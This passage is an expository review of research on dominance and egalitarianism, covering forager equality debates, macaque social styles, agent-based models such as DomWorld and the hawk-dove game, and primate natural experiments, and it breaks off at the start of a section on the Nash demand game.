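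For *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson and colleagues first searched a global collection of writing on 73 foraging cultures, and the 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They then narrowed the study to Africa, partly because the foragers there were among the most consistently egalitarian. That is a reasonable way to study how equality works, but it can't show how common equality is or was. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) similarly criticizes writers who have sometimes treated the Ju/'hoansi as typical of all foragers. Altschul cites a study of 60 societies in which deference to superiors appeared as a virtue 133 times and never as a vice.

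The dispute matters more for claims about human nature than for claims about power. If foragers with rich fishing grounds and full storehouses had nobles, foraging alone does not make people equal. That would fit the explanation based on storage and exit, and would count against the idea that humans acquired a fixed taste for equality during a long egalitarian past.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, dispute that these societies are equal, citing inequality in nominally egalitarian groups across seven domains, including leadership, gender, reproduction and control of land. They propose to call a society egalitarian when circumstances let most of its members secure their own food, status and autonomy. On their account, people demand a share of the meat because they want meat, and mock a braggart because they dislike being below him. Equality is a by-product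 of many people looking after themselves, none of whom can easily be pushed aside. Meliou and Ramoglou (2026), in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, reply that people within one society differ in their ability to secure these things, depending on the combination of social positions they hold. The meat reserved for Hadza men is an example.

An experiment with the Hadza offers some evidence about what people want when nobody can pressure them. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and colleagues gave 117 adults some banana chips and told them how many an unnamed campmate had. Each person could give chips to the campmate or take some from them. The interviews took place away from camp, and the researchers promised anonymity, so no one could demand a share or complain afterwards. When people started with more than the campmate, only 40.9 per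 cent gave any away.

Most of the Hadza participants kept an unfair advantage when they could do so unseen, even though they live under one of the strictest sharing norms on record. The press account describes no version in which the campmate could see the choice, so it lacks the comparison needed to show whether being unseen made the difference. A few banana chips may also mean less to people than meat. Still, the result is consistent with the Hadza sharing largely because others can insist on it, though the fact that two-fifths gave something away suggests that insistence isn't the whole explanation.

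## What steep and shallow dominance goes with across primate species

Closely related monkey species differ greatly in how far the strong control the weak. Primatologists have studied these differences most closely in macaques, a genus of about 22 species. Most macaques live in similar groups, where females stay for life with their maternal relatives and males leave at sexual maturity. But a low-ranking rhesus female seldom fights back when attacked, while a low-ranking Tonkean female often does. If the balance of power shapes norms, these species should also differ in how they make peace, share food and cooperate.

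### How primatologists measure despotism

In *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), Vehrencamp distinguished the two kinds of society by how unequally group members benefit from living together. Hemelrijk notes in *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* (1999) that these benefits are hard to estimate, so researchers usually study the dominance hierarchy instead. They therefore know more about which animals yield to others than about how the benefits of group living are divided.

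Observers record which animal threatens, attacks or displaces which, and how the other responds. They use these records to calculate several measures:

- Linearity runs from 0 to 1 and is high when all the animals fit into one rank order, so that if A dominates B and B dominates C, A also dominates C.
- Steepness also runs from 0 to 1. Researchers score each animal on its wins and losses, and take the slope of those scores against rank.
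- Directional consistency shows how one-sided aggression is. If A attacks B nine times and B attacks A once, the index for that pair is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.
- Counter-aggression is the share of attacks in which the victim retaliates.
- Conciliatory tendency shows how often a fight brings forward the next friendly contact between the opponents.
- Tolerance at food is usually the share of the group that feeds together at a small patch.

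A dominance hierarchy can be perfectly linear but very shallow, as when every animal wins 11 out of 20 contests against each animal below it.

Measuring the conciliatory tendency requires a baseline, because two animals might have groomed each other anyway. In *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)*, Duboscq, Micheletta and colleagues (2013) watched 36 females in two groups on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi for 2,480 hours. They compared the minutes after a fight with a control period on another day when the same two females were close together. In one group, friendly contact came sooner after the fight in 45 per cent of comparisons and sooner in the control period in 4 per cent. The difference, 41 per cent, is the conciliatory tendency. Across both groups, the typical female retaliated in 27 per cent of aggressive interactions, and bites were rare.

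The results depend on which behaviour observers count and how many interactions they record. For one of these groups, Duboscq and colleagues calculated a steepness of 0.42 from fights with a clear loser, but 0.69 from displacements, in which one female walks up and the other leaves. In *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026) analysed 156 tables of wins and losses from 38 primate species. Hierarchies were steeper where researchers had recorded more interactions, and less linear where more pairs had no recorded contest. A group can therefore look more despotic than another partly because researchers recorded more of its interactions.

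### Thierry's four grades

The primatologist Bernard Thierry sorted macaque species into four grades of social style, based mainly on relations between adult females. In grade 1, fights are severe, victims rarely retaliate, and opponents seldom reconcile. Rank and kinship strongly limit who associates with whom, and a subordinate silently bares her teeth to show submission. In grade 4, fights are milder, victims often retaliate, females groom a wide range of partners, and the same display mostly accompanies friendly contact.

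Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk (2009), in *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model*, compiled published conciliatory tendencies, which rise with grade for these species:

| Grade | Example species | Conciliatory tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most despotic) | Rhesus, Japanese | About 7%, 10% |
| 2 | Long-tailed | About 18% |
| 3 | Barbary, bonnet, stumptailed | About 20%, 29%, 35% |
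| 4 (most tolerant) | Tonkean, crested | About 50%, 50% |

Other species fit less well. Pigtailed macaques count as despotic but have a conciliatory tendency of about 32 per cent, and lion-tailed macaques reach about 70 per cent, well above the species in grade 4. Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues treated both as outliers. The conciliatory tendencies of despotic and egalitarian species overlap only when these two are included.

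Steepness also fits the grades poorly. When Duboscq and colleagues compared studies of females living in natural conditions, steepness varied too much within grades, and even within species, to show a clear trend. The grades therefore describe how animals handle conflict more accurately than how unevenly wins are spread among them.

### Food or ancestry

Carel van Schaik proposed an ecological explanation for why some hierarchies are steeper than others in 1989, and Sterck, Watts and van Schaik extended it in 1997. When food comes in patches that one animal can guard, such as a small fruiting tree, who eats depends on rank. Females then gain by fighting for rank and helping their relatives keep theirs, which produces steep hierarchies organised by family. When food is spread thinly, females have nothing to guard and little reason to fight for rank. Competition between groups can soften a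 steep hierarchy, because dominant females who need subordinates' help against neighbouring groups have reason not to drive them away.

In Vehrencamp's model, dominants can skew resources in their own favour only until subordinates would do better elsewhere, which is the same limit a bully faces in a foraging camp.

The rival explanation is that related species behave alike because they inherited their dominance style from a common ancestor. Spicher and colleagues tested for this with Pagel's lambda, a statistic that is 0 when relatedness does not predict a trait and 1 when species resemble one another as closely as expected if the trait changed gradually along the family tree. Lambda was 0.81 for the steepness of female hierarchies, but close to 0 for male steepness and for linearity in either sex. *Measuring dominance certainty and assessing its impact on individual and societal health*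 also reports a strong effect of ancestry on how clearly wins and losses across a group place each animal above or below the others, based on 34 groups from ten macaque species.

Dominance styles also seem to persist despite large changes in living conditions. The wild crested macaques mostly behaved within the range other researchers had found in captive or provisioned grade 4 groups. This is hard to explain if current food supply determines the style, since zoo animals don't have to compete for fruiting trees.

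But ancestry does not explain why a style arose. Food may have shaped an ancestor's temperament, which its descendants then kept. Both grade 4 species in the table come from Sulawesi, so they share an island as well as recent ancestors. Comparisons between living species can't fully separate the two explanations.

### How DomWorld turns fights into ranks

Thierry argued that the traits of each style are linked, so that more intense aggression and stronger favouritism towards kin bring the others with them. Hemelrijk tested an even simpler idea: that the intensity of aggression would be enough. In her computer model, DomWorld, eight agents move around an empty space and try to stay near one another. They have no relatives, and the model contains no food. When one agent comes within two units of another, the following happens:

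1. The agent compares its dominance value, Dᵢ, with the other's, Dⱼ. Its chance of winning is p = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ).
2. It runs an imaginary fight, which it wins with probability p. If it loses, it leaves the other alone.
3. If it wins, it attacks, and a new random draw with the same probability decides the real fight.
4. Both values change by the same amount in opposite directions:

   Dᵢ becomes Dᵢ + (w − p)s

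   Dⱼ becomes Dⱼ − (w − p)s

Here w is 1 if the attacker wins and 0 if it loses, and s is the intensity of aggression.
5. The loser flees and the winner chases it a short way.

A high s represents biting, which has a large effect on later contests, while a low s represents threats and slaps. Values can't fall below 0.01.

Suppose two females both start with a value of 8, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. With s = 0.8, a win adds 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 to the winner's value and takes 0.4 from the loser's. They now have 8.4 and 7.6, and the winner's chance in the next fight is 52.5 per cent. With s = 0.1, the same win moves them only to 8.05 and 7.95. If one female wins ten fights in a row, the gap becomes much larger:

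| Intensity | Values after ten wins | Winner's chance in the next fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.49 and 7.51 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 11.21 and 4.79 | 70% |

An unexpected win shifts the values more than an expected one. In the fiercer pair, an eleventh win for the favourite would shift each value by 0.24, whereas a win for the other female would shift each by 0.56, so ranks can still reverse.

Hemelrijk ran the model ten times at high intensity (0.8 for females and 1.0 for males) and ten times at low intensity (0.1 and 0.2). At high intensity, some agents lost repeatedly and fled towards the edge of the group, leaving the high-ranking agents in the centre. Attacks went mostly in one direction, and agents met less often because they were further apart. At low intensity, the agents' dominance values stayed close together, they attacked one another more evenly, and high-ranking agents were no more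 central than others. Changing only the intensity produced differences resembling those between despotic and egalitarian macaques.

Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues added grooming to the model. An agent that expects to lose a fight may groom the other agent instead, especially if it is anxious. Among females, the standard deviation of dominance values was 86 per cent of the average at high intensity and 11 per cent at low intensity. The conciliatory tendency was 7–17 per cent at high intensity and 16–22 per cent at low intensity. The agents had no memory of whom they had fought, and this apparent peace-making depended on opponents still being near each other. When agents chose partners regardless of distance, the conciliatory tendency fell to 0–5 per cent.

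This version is weaker evidence that intensity alone is responsible, because the groups also differed in sex ratio. The high-intensity groups had ten females and two males, and the low-intensity groups had eight females and four males. The researchers had also adjusted the model to match grooming and reconciliation in despotic macaques, so the low-intensity figures are more informative. Those figures fall mostly below the 20–50 per cent the researchers give for real egalitarian species.

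There is some support for the model's less obvious prediction that females outrank males more often at high intensity, because more males lose their initial lead in values. In *Female Dominance over Males in Primates*, Hemelrijk, Wantia and Isler (2008) compared each female in a group with each male and calculated how often the female ranked higher. The median was 23 per cent in 16 groups of despotic macaques and zero in six groups of egalitarian ones. Most of the egalitarian groups had only one male, however, and female dominance tends to rise with the proportion of males, so group composition may explain part of the difference.

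The model's method of updating ranks has also been criticised. In *On using the DomWorld model to evaluate dominance ranking methods*, de Vries (2009) showed that a single fight changes the odds far too much between low-ranking agents. If two agents both have a value of 0.5 and s is 0.8, one win moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, so the winner's chance of winning again jumps from 50 to 90 per cent. De Vries proposed multiplying the values after a fight instead of adding to them. He also noted that the model does not produce the one-way dominance typical of many monkeys. In *Agent-based models as scientific methodology*, Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2011) rebuilt DomWorld and found other significant mismatches with macaques, but concluded that the model could be extended to correct them while keeping its basic explanation.

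DomWorld also leaves out coalitions and migration, the two things that did most to restrain powerful people in foraging bands. But it shows that a steep hierarchy can develop among agents of the same sex that start out equal and all follow the same rule. The top agent attacks more than the others only because it expects to win more, and it would attack less among stronger agents.

### Small groups and the cost of fighting

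*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* studies the question with the hawk-dove game, a version of Chicken in which hawks are willing to fight for food and doves yield. Two doves share food worth b, a hawk takes all of it when it meets a dove, and two hawks fight, losing a total of c, so each gets (b − c)/2 on average.

If a fraction h of a large, well-mixed population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

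Hawk: h(b − c)/2 + (1 − h)b

Dove: (1 − h)b/2

Hawks and doves do equally well when h = b/c, where h is the share of hawks, b is the value of the food and c is the harm from fighting. If the harm is twice the value of the food, half the population should be hawks. But only 10 to 12 per cent were hawks in simulated groups whose young never left and which split in two on reaching 12 to 20 members. The share rose with group size but stayed well below half, even when groups could grow to 80.

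This is probably because offspring inherit their parent's strategy and stay nearby, so hawks often meet other hawks. With b = 6 and c = 12, two hawks lose 3 each and two doves gain 3 each, so groups of doves grow faster. The advantage depends on the young staying nearby. In another set of simulations, where theory predicted 75 per cent hawks, small groups reached that level once more than half the young moved to other groups.

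The model measures despotism by the share of hawks, but its agents don't differ in strength and have no ranks. It therefore explains when pressing a claim is advantageous, but not how power shapes norms. Small groups also aren't necessary for tolerance in real macaques, since the crested macaques on Sulawesi lived in groups of about 60 and 80.

The hawk-dove game and DomWorld seem to disagree about the effects of intense fighting because they define intensity differently. In the hawk-dove game, intensity is the damage a fight does, and more damage produces fewer hawks. In DomWorld, it is how much a fight changes the odds of winning the next one, and larger changes produce steeper hierarchies. A single bite can both injure an animal and change its odds in the next fight. How animals respond when fighting becomes too harmful depends on whether they can tell who is stronger. Doves can't, so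 they split the food, whereas the individuals in Gavrilets's model of bullying could, so the weaker ones gave up their food.

### Cooperation where ranks are steep

Primatologists have often linked cooperation to tolerance, which suggests that despotic species should cooperate less. Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, studying 13 groups of captive macaques from six species that cover all four grades. Not every group took every test.

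In the cooperation test, two animals had to pull opposite ends of a string at the same time to bring a platform with food within reach. If only one pulled, the string came loose. The food lay in two trays, too far apart for one animal to take from both. Animals took part voluntarily within their own groups, and only those that had learned to use the apparatus counted as possible partners.

Groups succeeded in between 8 and 61 per cent of trials. A higher grade means a more tolerant society, and pairs in the more despotic groups tended to do better. After allowing for group size, the correlation between grade and success across nine groups was −0.85, with an 89 per cent credible interval from −0.96 to −0.54. But a smaller share of possible pairs in the more despotic groups cooperated at least once: 32 per cent in grade 1, 37 per cent in grade 2, 46 per cent in grade 3 and 89 per cent in grade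 4.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain this by partner choice. In a despotic group, an animal depends heavily on a few relatives and allies, tolerates them more than others, and works well with them. Among 214 pairs, animals were more likely to cooperate if they were related, tolerated each other at food, or tended to provide food for others. Among the 80 pairs that cooperated, only tolerance predicted how often they succeeded. The researchers also simulated grooming in groups whose hierarchies varied in steepness. Steep hierarchies produced fewer but more stable bonds, mainly between animals close in rank, although the difference disappeared under some assumptions about how fast bonds grow and fade.

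The large correlation is less secure than it looks. Grade had no detectable effect when the researchers analysed individual pairs. It was also only loosely related to measured steepness (r = −0.33 across 12 groups, with an interval that included zero), though the link was stronger among adult females alone (r = −0.61). Group size may also explain some of the apparent pickiness in despotic groups. The Japanese macaque group had about 170 members, while the three crested macaque groups had four to six, and an animal with three companions has less scope to be selective than one with dozens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find that any given pair was less likely to cooperate in a larger group.

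### Who gets to eat

The same team scattered peanuts over a plot and counted how many animals fed there together. The more despotic groups tended to be more tolerant, the opposite of what one would expect from their grades. Amici, Widdig and colleagues (2020), in *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance*, had found a similar pattern in the wild. They studied 131 animals in four groups, one from each grade. In 60 sessions per group, they spread banana or sweet potato over a four-metre square, with about four pieces for every ten adults, and recorded which animals got any.

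| Species (grade) | Steepness | Average share of group getting food |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese (1) | 0.255 | 8% |
| Long-tailed (2) | 0.259 | 36% |
| Barbary (3) | 0.234 | 12% |
| Moor (4) | 0.163 | 11% |

In Amici and colleagues' statistical model, going from the moor macaques' steepness to that of the long-tailed macaques multiplies the odds that an animal gets food by about 1.9. But the model treats 240 sessions from only four groups as independent observations. The pattern also depends on the long-tailed macaques, since the Japanese macaques had almost the same steepness but the lowest share. The long-tailed group lived in Kuala Lumpur, and Amici and colleagues speculate that easy access to food in the city may have reduced competition.

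High-ranking animals got more food in all four groups, as did animals that spent time near well-connected companions. The advantage of high rank wasn't clearly larger in groups with steeper hierarchies, though four groups are too few to rule out a difference. Steepness alone may therefore be a poor guide to how unequally a group divides its food.

These studies undermine the general assumption that despotic groups cooperate less. They don't establish that despotism makes animals cooperate more, because the samples are small and the species differ in much besides power. The more consistent difference is that animals in despotic groups work with fewer partners. A low-ranking animal may do so because few others will tolerate it, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the arrangement is fair. The string test also gave each partner its own tray, which kept a dominant animal from taking the whole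 reward. If all the food were in one tray that the dominant animal could guard, a subordinate would have much less reason to pull.

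## Primate groups whose membership or power structure changed

Comparing species does not show whether an individual animal would behave differently under a different balance of power. A rhesus macaque may fight as it does because it grew up among other rhesus macaques, or because it inherited a rhesus temperament. Researchers can learn more when a group loses members, takes in new ones or faces new conditions, which is the closest natural counterpart to training. They can then compare animals of the same species, and sometimes the same animals, under different circumstances.

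### The baboons of Forest Troop

Male olive baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, join another, and compete there for rank. Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, describe how Forest Troop, in Kenya's Masai Mara Reserve, lost its most aggressive males. In the early 1980s a tourist lodge greatly expanded its open rubbish pit, a kilometre from the trees where the troop slept. Another troop already fed at the pit, so a Forest Troop male who wanted refuse had to compete with its males. Seven did so regularly. They were more aggressive than the eight who stayed away, but no older and no higher in rank on average. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 the disease had killed all seven and no other member of Forest Troop.

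The troop was bound to become milder at that point. Suppose the seven had each started ten fights a month and the other eight had started four. The average would have fallen from 6.8 to 4 without any baboon changing its behaviour. This is selection, not learning, and is similar to a developer discarding the most aggressive agents in a population.

The troop's later behaviour is harder to explain. Sapolsky and Share stopped recording behaviour and only counted the troop's members until 1993. By then every adult male had arrived since the outbreak, but the troop still had its milder manner. Sapolsky and Share compared ten males observed in the troop in 1993–96 with 31 males from Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away, and 19 Forest Troop males from before the outbreak.

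Forest Troop differed from the comparison groups mainly in which animals were the targets of aggression. Its males had about as many aggressive encounters as males in the comparison groups, and the top male kept his position for about a year in each. But in the comparison groups, about 80 per cent of the encounters in which one male gave way to another were between males more than two ranks apart. Sapolsky and Share regard these as harassment rather than real competition, because the higher-ranking male nearly always wins. Such encounters were significantly rarer in the later Forest Troop, where males mostly contested rank with near equals. The males there also attacked females less, and spent more time grooming with them than the Talek males did.

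De Waal (2004) wrote in *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published alongside the study, that aggressive incidents dropped dramatically and that the troop remained less aggressive. The comparison supports the narrower claim that strong males picked on weak males and females less. Low-ranking males seem to have benefited. Before the outbreak they had higher resting levels of stress hormones than high-ranking males, but in 1993–96 they did not. An anxiety-inducing drug made low-ranking Talek males scratch themselves and grind their jaws more, but had no such effect on low-ranking males in Forest Troop.

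### How newcomers might have picked it up

Sapolsky and Share considered four ways in which the milder manner could have passed to new males:

- Instruction: residents reward newcomers for behaving mildly or punish them for behaving roughly.
- Observation: newcomers copy the resident males.
- Facilitation: with few aggressive males around, females are friendlier to all males, and newcomers become less aggressive in response.
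- Self-selection: mild males choose to join a mild troop.

To test these ideas, the researchers compared five males who joined Forest Troop with 12 who joined the comparison groups. The five attacked females and pushed them away from feeding and resting places as often as newcomers did elsewhere, which counts against self-selection. Resident males treated the five as roughly as residents treated newcomers elsewhere. Females groomed them sooner and more often, and sat closer to them, than females did elsewhere. But in the 20 minutes after a newcomer was friendly or aggressive, females were no more or less friendly to him than usual, so they don't seem to have been rewarding good behaviour. That leaves observation and facilitation as explanations, although five newcomers are too few to rule out weak forms of instruction.

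A male who had learned to be mild by watching others might stay mild in another troop. One who was mild only because the females were friendly and the other males left him alone would probably become rougher among rougher companions. Sapolsky and Share asked what happens to males born in Forest Troop when they move away, but had no data. They expected a single mild male to be at a disadvantage in an ordinary troop, but thought two who arrived together and stayed mild with each other might have an advantage.

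The outbreak also left about two females for every male, so males may have had less reason to fight. To check this, Sapolsky and Share looked at five published studies of troops with at least two females per male. On every measure they could compare, those troops were more like the comparison groups than like Forest Troop. A shortage of males therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain Forest Troop's behavior, though other researchers had studied those troops in other places.

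A more basic problem is that ten males in one troop are not ten independent cases, because they share the same females, food and companions. The statistical tests treat each male in each year as a separate data point, so they can show that this troop differed from the others, but not that losing aggressive males generally has this effect. Also, nobody recorded behaviour during the years when newcomers replaced the survivors. De Waal doubted that a single study without an experiment could settle how the change was passed on.

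Even so, one troop is enough to refute the idea that male baboons inevitably harass the weakest, and it shows that milder behavior can outlast the males who began it. The stability of this behavior is uncertain. Sapolsky and Share warned that many males arriving at once, or a single male who exploited the others' restraint, could destroy it.

### Rhesus juveniles among stumptails

De Waal and Johanowicz (1993) deliberately changed young monkeys' companions in an earlier experiment, reported in *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*. Rhesus macaques seldom make up after a fight, whereas stumptailed macaques often do. The researchers housed juveniles of the two species together for five months, then observed the rhesus juveniles with only their own species. Control rhesus juveniles of the same ages and sexes went through the same procedure without meeting any stumptails.

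The rhesus juveniles who had lived with stumptails came to reconcile after three times as large a share of their fights as those who had not. The difference grew gradually while the two species lived together and persisted after they were separated. Grooming became less frequent over time, so the extra reconciliation wasn't part of a general increase in friendly contact.

The rhesus juveniles' rate of reconciliation rose gradually and stayed high after the stumptails left, and both patterns suggest learning. If the juveniles had reconciled only because stumptails made it easy, they should have stopped once the stumptails were gone. The matched controls also make it unlikely that they simply became more conciliatory with age. These results are better evidence of a lasting disposition than those of the baboon study.

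The role of power in this change is less clear. According to de Waal's later commentary, the stumptails dominated the mixed groups and physical aggression was rare. The rhesus juveniles therefore had both more conciliatory companions and less power. Separating the two effects would also require groups in which the rhesus monkeys were dominant, to test whether they would still learn from the stumptails or the stumptails would become more like them. The experiment also measured behavior after fights, which provides little evidence about whether the animals would take food from a weaker partner.

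*In Tune with Others* (de Waal and Bonnie, 2009) cautions that experiments that rely on contact between species have limited ecological relevance, because wild monkeys mostly learn from their own species. Adults may also adapt much faster than these juveniles did. Sapolsky and Share cite an experiment in which researchers moved female baboons between groups of two species with different social structures, and the females adopted the new structure within hours. Such a quick change looks more like a response to new companions than a slowly acquired habit, and it may reverse just as quickly.

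### Powerful monkeys who break up fights

Forest Troop became milder after it lost seven aggressive males, but a group of captive pigtailed macaques in Georgia became more violent whenever researchers removed three powerful males. *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) reports on this group of 84. Three of its four adult males and the top-ranking female did most of the policing, meaning they intervened in other animals' fights, often without taking sides, and ended or calmed them.

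The researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours on randomly chosen days, about once every two weeks for 20 weeks. The males could still see and hear the others but had very little physical contact with them. Observers recorded 78 hours without the males and 156 hours on ordinary days. The group had about seven conflicts an hour in both conditions (570 and 1,111 in all). But when the males were away, the remaining animals were more aggressive on average, bit more often, and more often joined attacks that others had started. They also played less, received less grooming and reconciled less often.

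Low-ranking animals started fewer attacks on higher-ranking ones during these hours, and Flack and colleagues conclude that hierarchy mattered more without the three males. A struggle for the males' positions should have made such attacks more common. No other animal took over their policing, not even the top-ranking female, who stayed with the group throughout.

The effect on the whole group was large compared with the amount of policing, since fewer than a fifth of fights received an effective intervention. The presence of powerful animals may therefore have been enough to keep some fights from spreading. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, studied how policing affected who spent time with whom. Removing three males also removes some of the other animals' partners, so the researchers created a baseline by deleting every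 contact with those males from the records of ordinary days. They then compared this baseline with the records from days when the males were absent.

Without the males, the remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners than this baseline predicted, but the number of companions they sat in contact with didn't change significantly. Animals that sat near each other also formed tighter cliques.

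The three males' power rested largely on how others regarded them, and they received a disproportionate share of the group's silent bared-teeth displays of submission. Flack and colleagues argue that effective policing needs this very unequal distribution of power, presumably because two fighting animals are unlikely to turn on a third who could easily beat either of them. Among the Ju/'hoansi, by contrast, Wiessner thought that punishing was safe because nobody was powerful enough to retaliate. Keeping the peace can evidently carry little risk when power is very equal, and also when it is very unequal if the strongest use their power to stop fights.

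*Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees seldom police one another, although their groups usually include individuals with enough authority to do so. It suggests that policing occurs mainly when relationships are unstable, such as after top-ranking animals swap places or adults join or leave, and that it may also depend on a powerful individual's personality.

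In the pigtailed macaque experiment, researchers chose when to remove the males, which makes it much more likely that the males' absence caused the changes. But the experiment covered only one captive group and absences of ten hours. Flack and colleagues couldn't say whether the group would have split, adjusted or settled into a new system if the males had stayed away. To check whether losing any animal would have the same effect, they used the permanent removal of one sick, low-ranking female. This produced no similar disruption, but one such female is a poor match for three large males. They also didn't measure who got the best food, so the males may have kept the peace and still taken more than their share.

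### Coalitions of female bonobos

Power can also come from allies. Male bonobos are larger than females on average, yet females often outrank them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of this power. In a review, Altschul points to coalitions. Female bonobos readily band together, even when they are not close relatives, usually to attack a male who has been aggressive towards one of them. Altschul adds that this may prevent despotic males from emerging, much as coalitions restrain would-be dominants in foraging bands.

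Female chimpanzees are less sociable than female bonobos and form coalitions less often, and male chimpanzees hold more power over them. This fits the explanation that female bonobos get their power from coalitions but can't establish it, because the two species differ in many other ways. Bonobo coalitions also don't make everyone equal, since females support their sons and a male's rank depends partly on his mother's.

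Experiments on macaques give more direct evidence that rank depends on allies. A young female normally comes to rank just below her mother, because her relatives support her against some opponents and not others. In experiments De Waal describes, researchers controlled which relatives were present, and dominant females who lost their relatives' support could no longer keep their rank. A female's success in a powerful position may therefore be poor evidence of what she could do without her family.

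### Cayo Santiago after the hurricane

Sometimes a group's members stay much the same while the environment changes what they gain from one another. In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63 per cent of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico where rhesus macaques live. Afterwards, temperatures in exposed places regularly rose above 40°C, while shaded places were about 7°C cooler. Rhesus macaques are among the most despotic primates, so one might expect the strongest to drive the others out of the shade.

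Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, found the opposite. They used records of 790 adults in seven groups from 2013 to 2022, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic, and counted how often each animal was within two metres of another. Their measure of proximity rose from an average of 0.18 before the hurricane to 0.58 the following year. It later fell but was still clearly above its old level after five years. Aggression declined, even though the monkeys spent more time close together. The island's total population had barely changed, so crowding doesn't explain the increase in proximity.

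Being close to others also became linked to survival. Among 431 adults tracked after the hurricane, 155 of whom died, an animal with about 13 more companions than another had a 42 per cent lower risk of death. Testard and colleagues found no such link among 617 adults before the hurricane, 111 of whom died. The link after the hurricane was stronger for closeness in the hot afternoons than in the mornings, as one would expect if access to shade kept the monkeys alive.

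The monkeys sat close together even when they weren't crowding under the few remaining trees. Closeness in the morning almost doubled, and 41 per cent of the occasions in 2019 when monkeys sat close together were in exposed places. Sharing shade may have made them more tolerant in general. Lauren Brent, one of the researchers, said in the University of Exeter's announcement that the team had not expected the monkeys to be so flexible, and that other species might not be.

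This is good evidence that the behaviour of a despotic species can change for years, but the reason for the change is less certain. The researchers had no similar island that escaped the hurricane for comparison. Healthy monkeys may also find it easier to stay near others, so their health may explain part of the link with survival. The study also doesn't show that dominant animals had lost power. They may have had less reason to use it, because a large patch of shade, unlike a fruit, can be shared by several monkeys.

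### Chimpanzee groups that grew up and grew old

Even without a disaster, a group's membership changes every year as animals are born, mature and die. *Cofeeding tolerance in chimpanzees depends on group composition* (DeTroy, Ross and colleagues, 2021) reports on four neighbouring groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia from 2011 to 2018. The smallest had ten to 14 members and the largest 42 to 52. Each year the researchers repeatedly put peanuts in a feeding area and counted what share of the group was there at set times. Because animals leave as the food runs out, they estimated what that share would have been before any of the peanuts had gone.

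The share differed between groups and changed within them from year to year. It was lower when a group had many infants under three, and higher when it had many females aged five to 12. Records of individual chimpanzees show that mothers of young infants were less likely than other animals to enter the feeding area, and particularly unlikely to be there with adult or adolescent males. They were probably protecting their infants from aggression. A group could therefore seem to become less tolerant because several females had given birth, even if no chimpanzee had become more hostile.

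The effect of young females is harder to interpret. DeTroy and colleagues suggest that more of them were sexually receptive, which makes chimpanzees more sociable. But the young females themselves were no more likely than older ones to join in the feeding.

The differences between groups shrank but did not disappear when DeTroy and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate what would have happened if all the groups had had the same composition. The same groups remained the most and least tolerant. The groups may have learned different habits, or a few influential individuals may have affected how tolerant the others were. Changes in power could also have contributed, because three of the groups acquired a new top-ranking male during the study, but there were too few such changes to analyse their effect.

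### Habits, companions and payoffs

A group can behave differently because its members have learned a norm, because different animals are present, or because different behaviour now brings benefits. Reversing whatever changed can help separate these explanations. A learned norm should persist for at least a while, but behaviour that depends on particular companions or benefits should change when those change.

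| Group | What changed | Was it reversed? | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus juveniles | Stumptails moved in | Yes | The juveniles went on reconciling more often |
| Pigtailed macaques | Three powerful males left | Yes, the same day | The group calmed down again |
| Chimfunshi chimpanzees | Births, deaths and ageing | In part, as infants grew up | Tolerance followed the group's composition |
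| Forest Troop | Aggressive males died | No, females still far outnumbered males | Unknown |
| Cayo Santiago macaques | Most of the shade disappeared | No, tree cover was still low after five years | Unknown |

The pigtailed macaques' fights must have become milder again when the males returned, because days with and without them alternated over the same 20 weeks. Their behaviour evidently depended on whether the males were present. The monkeys on Cayo Santiago may have learned to be tolerant, but tolerance still benefited them, so a lasting habit would look the same as a continuing response to the heat. If the trees grew back, researchers could test which it was by seeing whether the monkeys stayed tolerant.

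More than one of these causes probably affected Forest Troop. The deaths changed who was present, and the females' friendliness may then have given newcomers less reason to be rough. Some newcomers may also have learned a lasting habit.

The rhesus juveniles are therefore the clearest case of behaviour that outlasted the conditions in which it arose. However, they learned to make peace in groups that other animals dominated, so their case is not evidence about habits that animals learn while dominant.

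## How unequal bargaining power tilts the conventions learners reach

Temperament, relatives and old quarrels all affect how monkeys treat each other, which makes it hard to tell how much of their behaviour the balance of power explains. Modellers can start with agents that have none of these. In the models described here, simple learners bargain repeatedly over a resource, and the modeller sets how much their power differs, if at all.

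### The demand game

In 1950 John Nash introduced what is now called the Nash demand game. Two players each demand part of a resource. If the demands fit within it, both players get what they asked for. If the demands exceed it, each gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it has to fall back on without a deal. A worker with savings and another job offer has a higher disagreement payoff than a worker with neither.

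Nash argued that rational players would choose the division that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

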